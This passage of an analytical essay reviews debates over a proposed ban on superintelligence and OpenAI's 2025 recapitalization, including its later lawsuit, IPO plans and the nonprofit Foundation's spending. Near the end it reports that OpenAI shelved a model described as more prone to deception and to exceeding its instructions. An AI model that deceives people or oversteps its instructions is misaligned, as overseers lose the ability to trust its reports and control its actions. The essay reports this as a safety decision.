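He placed the new statement between the other two. It goes further than the CAIS sentence but doesn't call for a halt to ordinary AI development. On his reading, it would forbid only actions with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence under anything like present conditions. He added that the loudest critics didn't expect superintelligence within the next few years, so by their own forecasts a reasonable version of the ban would hardly affect AI development in that time. This is a good reply to those critics, but it doesn't address the ban's drawbacks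 if superintelligence is close, which is when the ban would matter most.

### The dispute with Dean Ball

Ball called the statement counterproductive and silly, and said nobody would feel good about signing a concrete version of it. He argued that without global coordination, someone would build superintelligence soon after it became possible. But preventing that everywhere would take a global organisation with "essentially unchecked power", which he thought would be worse.

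Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, endorsed Ball's argument and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter. Mowshowitz found this odd because Krishnan didn't expect even artificial general intelligence any time soon, and banning superintelligence would then be very different from stopping AI.

Mowshowitz also applied Ball's test to the alternative. If the only other option besides a global authority was to build superintelligence about as soon as possible, he didn't feel that was a nice policy to sign either. He didn't believe these were the only choices.

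The blogger Scott Alexander defended vague statements of values, arguing that people can first establish that many of them care about something and then work out specific plans. He also questioned Ball's assumptions about how a ban would work, and asked why a ban would be worse than doing nothing even if those assumptions were right.

Ball partly accepted a comparison with the movement to abolish slavery. He said he would have kept quiet if the statement had said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. The "until proven safe" part worried him because he couldn't see how existing research could continue under such a rule.

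This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed the statement. He had assumed the conditions were a concession to people like Ball. He considered the statement common sense and thought much of the work on an actual policy remained to be done. Mowshowitz agreed, and suspected that Ball would have objected to a permanent ban too.

Ball's phrase is also stricter than the statement, which requires scientific consensus and doesn't mention proof. When another participant argued that developers could prove a system safe before building it, Mowshowitz disagreed. He doesn't think anyone can prove a superintelligence safe. He thinks developers can only reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as with most other things.

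Max Tegmark, FLI's president, argued by analogy that people were right to call for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to enforce, and that he and Tegmark disagreed about the nature of intelligence. Ball preferred practical, incremental work that improves the odds of a good outcome. Mowshowitz supported such work but didn't expect it to be enough by itself, and saw no reason for it to crowd out bolder ideas.

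### Can common knowledge come before a plan?

Mowshowitz defended the statement mainly by arguing that it creates common knowledge, which exists when everyone knows something, knows that others know it, and so on. A senator who privately fears superintelligence may say nothing if she thinks her colleagues would laugh at her. A list of signatories that includes both Bannon and Rice makes it safer for her to speak, even though the statement doesn't specify legislation.

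This deals with the complaint that the statement is vague, since movements often agree on a goal before they agree on the means. But Ball's main objection was that every effective way of enforcing the ban would be worse than no ban. If he is right, letting more people know how many others want a ban doesn't help. Answering him requires describing at least one tolerable way to enforce a ban. Alexander at least challenged Ball's picture of enforcement, whereas Mowshowitz said there must be other options but didn't describe one in that post.

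The child labour analogy has the same weakness. Child labour laws are easier to enforce, as Mowshowitz agreed, though he wasn't convinced that this was relevant. The difference matters because a country can protect its own children whatever its neighbours do, but a ban on superintelligence fails if one capable country ignores it.

His narrow reading of the statement partly answers the worry about research, since most work has little chance of directly producing superintelligence and could continue. But someone would have to estimate that chance before each large training run, and the statement doesn't specify who.

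Ball's position also has a gap, because he judged the ban by its worst plausible enforcement without showing that this would be worse than a race to build something that might kill everyone. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how dangerous superintelligence would be, which arguments about open letters can't settle.

One of Mowshowitz's Substack readers objected instead to the second condition, "strong public buy-in". The reader wrote that fire, the printing press and the car had not met such a standard, so the statement looked like an excuse to hold back AI more or less forever. The examples don't quite fit, because the statement applies only to superintelligence. Still, it sets no threshold for buy-in, so opponents of superintelligence could always say that the public hadn't yet agreed.

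### Negative polarization

That week Ball also warned against negative polarization, in which people take a position because the other camp opposes it. Mowshowitz praised the warning and called Ball a "Worthy Opponent", but he refused to conclude that people who fear superintelligence should keep quiet and work only on small improvements. He accused some opponents of deliberately turning AI safety into a partisan fight and then blaming the people who had raised the alarm.

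This is hard to reconcile with his regret about the pause letter, which he condemned largely because of how opponents had used it. Opponents could use the new statement the same way, and Krishnan's "Stop AI" label suggests they had already begun. Mowshowitz answers that the new statement is much narrower, but a critic who wants to misrepresent it can ignore that. The mix of signatories probably protects it better, since neither party can easily dismiss a list that includes its own people.

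### After the statement

Congress has not passed anything like the ban. The closest it has come is the September 2026 Senate draft, which would let the government block particular models it considered unsafe.

A more detailed plan did appear in July 2026, when the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look*. Kokotajlo is one of the proposal's six authors. They want the major world powers to agree on a deal that includes a "verified slowdown" by the US and China. Several companies in several countries would scale up slowly instead of racing in secret. The companies would disclose "everything but the model weights" (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that outsiders could check their work.

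The proposal provides some of what Ball found missing. It sets out a way to slow development while spreading power across companies and countries, though it needs the US and China to cooperate. Unlike the statement, it aims for a date and assumes that people can delay superintelligence but not prevent it. Axios links it to *AI 2027*, the group's earlier forecast of how AI could go badly wrong, and doesn't mention the statement. The proposal shows that a signatory could produce a plan later, as Alexander and Kokotajlo had said, but not that the statement led to one. Kokotajlo told Axios that a good policy is worth recommending even to people who will probably ignore it.

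## OpenAI's recapitalization

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI announced that it had changed its corporate form, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It called the change a recapitalization, because its investors and the nonprofit that controls it had swapped their old rights to its profits for ordinary shares. In his 31 October post, *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Mowshowitz argued that the nonprofit had given up hundreds of billions of dollars, though he thought it had kept more power than he had expected.

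### The old structure

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary because it needed far more money than donors would give. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and could fire its chief executive. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their investment (100 times for the earliest investors), and any profit above that cap went to the nonprofit. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that if the company succeeded, "all but a fraction" of the value it created would be "returned to the world".

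The board fired Sam Altman in November 2023. Within days it took him back, and new directors replaced most of the old ones. The nonprofit formally had full control, but in practice it needed the support of employees and investors.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would have owned shares but lost control. Former employees, legal scholars and Nobel laureates urged the attorneys general to block the conversion. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control, but it still planned to remove the profit cap. Altman said the cap had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but not in "a world of many great AGI companies".

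Many newspapers called the October terms a win for the nonprofit. Mowshowitz thought the newspapers were comparing the terms with the abandoned plan, which he described as almost total expropriation. He said the outcome was like a mugger demanding all your money and settling for half.

### The October terms

The nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new PBC. Taylor (2025), the company's chair, valued that stake at about $130 billion in *Built to benefit everyone*. Microsoft received about 27%, worth $135 billion, and employees and other investors hold the remaining 47%.

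The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to get more shares later if a condition is met. OpenAI said the Foundation would receive "significant additional equity" if the share price had risen more than tenfold after 15 years, but didn't say how much. A tenfold rise from $500 billion would make OpenAI worth about $5 trillion, ignoring any new shares it issued. No company had ever been worth that much. Mowshowitz had no confidence that OpenAI would honour the warrant, given what had just happened to the nonprofit's previous rights.

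### How much did the nonprofit lose?

Mowshowitz put the loss at more than $250 billion and thought there was a plausible case for more than $500 billion, even if the new control rights were as good as the old ones. He left the full calculation to others. His main evidence was an estimate by the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine that the capped investors could collect about $272 billion in total. Mowshowitz thought the estimate was too low even when Levine made it, and OpenAI had raised more money since.

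The table below is illustrative and does not estimate the company's value. It takes Levine's figure as given and assumes that investors are paid first. If the company is worth V billion dollars, with V above 272, the nonprofit would have received V − 272 under the old rules and receives 0.26V under the new ones, so it loses 0.74V − 272.

| Company's value ($bn) | Nonprofit's share, old rules ($bn) | Nonprofit's share, new rules ($bn) | Result for the nonprofit |
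|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 52 | Gains 52 |
| 368 | 96 | 96 | Breaks even |
| 500 | 228 | 130 | Loses 98 |
| 1,000 | 728 | 260 | Loses 468 |

At OpenAI's $500 billion valuation that October, the loss is well under half of Mowshowitz's lower figure. But the illustration leaves out the warrant, which would reduce the loss if OpenAI became enormously valuable. It also leaves out money raised after Levine's estimate, which would reduce the loss because the newer investors' claims came ahead of the nonprofit's.

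Accounting for the third omission, uncertainty, supports Mowshowitz's case. A valuation of $500 billion is an average over many possible futures, and the nonprofit's old rights were worth most in the best of them. Suppose OpenAI had an even chance of ending up worth nothing or $1 trillion. The old rights would be worth $728 billion in the second case, and so $364 billion on average. Exchanging them for $130 billion in new shares would be a loss of $234 billion, close to his lower figure. Mowshowitz was making this point when he wrote that most of the money OpenAI makes in possible futures comes from profits above $1 trillion.

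His higher figure is harder to defend. If OpenAI is worth $500 billion, the nonprofit can't have lost more than $370 billion, the value of the 74% that others now own, even if the capped investors had been entitled to nothing. A loss of $500 billion requires a company worth roughly $1 trillion, the valuation at which OpenAI reportedly hoped to go public.

Mowshowitz also corrected the post and apologised. He had first written that the $500 billion valuation excluded the nonprofit's share, which would have made a 26% stake worth about $175 billion, but the valuation included it. Under the mistaken reading, the most the nonprofit could have lost was exactly $500 billion. He corrected the value of the stake but left his estimates of the loss unchanged.

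The journalist Garrison Lovely had used the economist Anton Korinek's assumptions to value OpenAI at $30.9 trillion. At that valuation, Microsoft would have received less than 1% under the old cap. Mowshowitz called the calculation "deeply silly" as a basis for a valuation.

LessWrong readers debated whether "theft" is the right word. OpenAI's board approved the deal unanimously, and one reader thought the idea of a company stealing from itself would baffle the public. Another answered that a charity's money is much closer to public property, so an unfair deal is a legitimate grievance even when the charity's directors agree to it.

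### Microsoft's share

Mowshowitz thought Microsoft's new stake was oddly large. According to the announcement, Microsoft had held 32.5% of the for-profit, excluding the effect of recent funding rounds. If that figure left out the nonprofit's rights, giving the nonprofit 26% should have reduced Microsoft's stake to 32.5% × 0.74, or about 24%. Microsoft got 27%, a difference worth about $15 billion at the October valuation. He guessed that Microsoft had insisted on owning more than the nonprofit, but said he had no inside information.

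The calculation depends on how he read the 32.5%. The announcement says this figure excludes recent funding rounds, but doesn't say it excludes the nonprofit. If the figure already accounted for the nonprofit's interest, new investors' shares could explain the whole fall to 27%.

Microsoft may also have been compensated for what it gave up. It could have objected to the conversion, and it gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. It also gained the freedom to develop some products with other companies and keep its consumer hardware to itself.

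In return, Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, now including any built after AGI. OpenAI had seemed able to end some of Microsoft's rights just by declaring that it had reached AGI, but an independent panel of experts must now verify the claim. Mowshowitz thought both companies had gained on some points, and that they had a lot of room to agree because OpenAI badly needed a deal.

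### What the attorneys general secured

Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, could each have gone to court to stop the conversion. Both agreed not to object, subject to conditions.

The nonprofit alone appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them. It has this power through a special class of shares that only it can give up. Any change to the PBC's mission requires the nonprofit's advance approval. On safety and security, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

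The Safety and Security Committee remains part of the nonprofit. It can order the company to reduce a risk or halt a release without giving a formal justification, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. It isn't allowed to consider competition, market timing or returns to shareholders. Its chair, initially the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board and can observe the PBC's board meetings but can't be a member of the PBC's board. Within a year, at least one more of the nonprofit's directors had to be someone who wasn't on the PBC's board.

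The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or mission, or to a move out of the state. California can hire experts to review the change at the nonprofit's expense. Delaware also gets advance notice of significant governance changes.

Mowshowitz was disappointed that both states had accepted the financial terms, but thought the control rights were about as good as anyone could hope for once OpenAI had decided to become a PBC. He wrote that they had "real teeth" and that, if they lasted and the nonprofit used them wisely, they would matter more than its share of the profits. Others had expected less, including Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, who hadn't thought the nonprofit would be able to replace directors.

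But he doubted that the rights would last. He compared the situation to a problem in AI alignment, in which someone holds power that conflicts with the interests of those around them, who keep trying to take it away. The nonprofit had already lost most of its claim on the profits that way. Mowshowitz expected that it would have to keep defending its position and would eventually lose, unless Altman truly wanted to be controlled.

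He also saw weaknesses in the terms. The two boards were initially identical except for Kolter, and Mowshowitz considered the nonprofit's board captured by Altman. Directors who sit on both boards are unlikely to remove themselves. The nonprofit could no longer fire the chief executive directly, which might matter in an emergency. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that the mission-only rule covers only "safety and security issues", and that OpenAI could define these narrowly enough to exclude launch dates and the allocation of computing power.

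Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen went further and called the nonprofit's control "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The nonprofit's board did at least try when it fired Sam Altman in 2023, but the attempt failed, which supports Weissman's broader point.

### The replies

OpenAI argued that the company's success would now benefit the mission. Taylor wrote that the nonprofit remained in control and would have major resources before AGI arrived, whereas the old profit rights might have paid nothing for years. The Foundation made an initial $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", which Altman said included technical safety, cybersecurity and the economic effects of AI. Mowshowitz accepted that this was a substantial sum if the Foundation spent it soon. But he considered health research outside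 the mission, thought "resilience" could mean almost anything, and expected much of the money to return to OpenAI as payment for its services.

A LessWrong reader disagreed about health, since curing diseases is one of the main ways AGI is supposed to benefit humanity. Another replied that companies will pay for profitable medical research anyway, while few funders are waiting to put $25 billion into making future AI safer.

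The need for investment is a stronger defence. OpenAI had told California that many potential investors had turned it down because of its structure, and part of a $40 billion investment led by SoftBank depended on a conversion. Mowshowitz accepted that new investors might refuse a cap. He didn't see why this required OpenAI to lift the cap on money it had already received, and he laughed at the idea that people who had invested at valuations below $200 billion would demand refunds when the company was worth $500 billion.

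That is a good answer about the early investors, but it assumes that OpenAI would still have been worth $500 billion if the conversion had failed. Several readers argued that it wouldn't have been, because buyers had paid that price expecting OpenAI to become a normal company. On the illustration's figures, the nonprofit gains from the conversion if OpenAI would otherwise have been worth less than $402 billion, so the conversion needed to account for only about a fifth of the company's value. That share would have to be larger once the chance of very large profits is included.

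Another reader concluded that without knowing the warrant's terms, nobody could tell whether a smaller share of a larger company was better or worse for the nonprofit. The same reader suggested a reason for the tenfold condition: Microsoft's shares were already worth about ten times the $13 billion it had invested, so another tenfold rise would bring its return to about 100 times, the level of the original cap. If this is right, the board meant the warrant to partly replace the cap.

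### What happened in 2026

Mowshowitz had called the lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, the last major obstacle to the conversion. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports his lawyer's argument that Musk's early donations of $38 million had created a charitable trust and that OpenAI breached it by turning to profit. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman*, whose headline refers to Brockman, reports that Musk wanted $150 billion in damages and the removal of Altman and Brockman.

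In May 2026 a federal judge and jury found that Musk had sued too late, as *OpenAI Confidentially Files for IPO on the Heels of SpaceX and Anthropic* reported. The ruling removed the lawsuit as an obstacle but did not settle whether the nonprofit had received a fair price.

OpenAI then moved towards listing its shares. In June 2026 it announced a confidential filing but said a listing might "be a while" (Axios, *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO*, 2026). The Journal's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* gave the company's valuation as $852 billion. In September Altman ruled out a listing that year because of work on safety and alignment (Stan, *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, 2026). By December OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027. It was also trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after investors showed too little interest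 in a larger round at a higher price (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

At a valuation of $852 billion, the nonprofit's loss in the illustration is about $358 billion, well above Mowshowitz's lower figure, though this excludes the claims of everyone who invested in the meantime. The growth also raised the value of the nonprofit's stake to more than $200 billion. Nobody can observe what OpenAI would have been worth under the old structure, but readers who thought the nonprofit might have gained now have to attribute more than 40% of the company's value to the conversion, instead of a fifth.

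PitchBook's *Q2 2026 An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) criticized OpenAI for not disclosing how many shares the warrant covers, which left investors unable to calculate how much it might dilute their own. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting the *New York Times*, reports from a tax filing that the Foundation held $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares at the end of 2025. Those rights are probably the warrant. If so, it offsets a little over a quarter of the $98 billion loss in the illustration.

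The Foundation has been slower to spend its money. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025. In early December 2026, *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, an article on the Chinese business site TMTPost, reported that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million. That is a much faster pace than in 2025, but committing the full $25 billion at that rate would still take more than 16 years. Mowshowitz had warned that the pledge would matter much less if the Foundation treated it as an endowment and spent it slowly.

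The best-known safety decision since the conversion came in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model. According to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions. Jackson called the decision "seemingly unilateral", and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) also reported it as OpenAI's own choice. Jackson gave the company credit for the decision but argued that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it.

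The decision shows that OpenAI will hold back a finished model for safety reasons. It provides little evidence about the power of the Safety and Security Committee, which matters most when the committee opposes a release the company wants.
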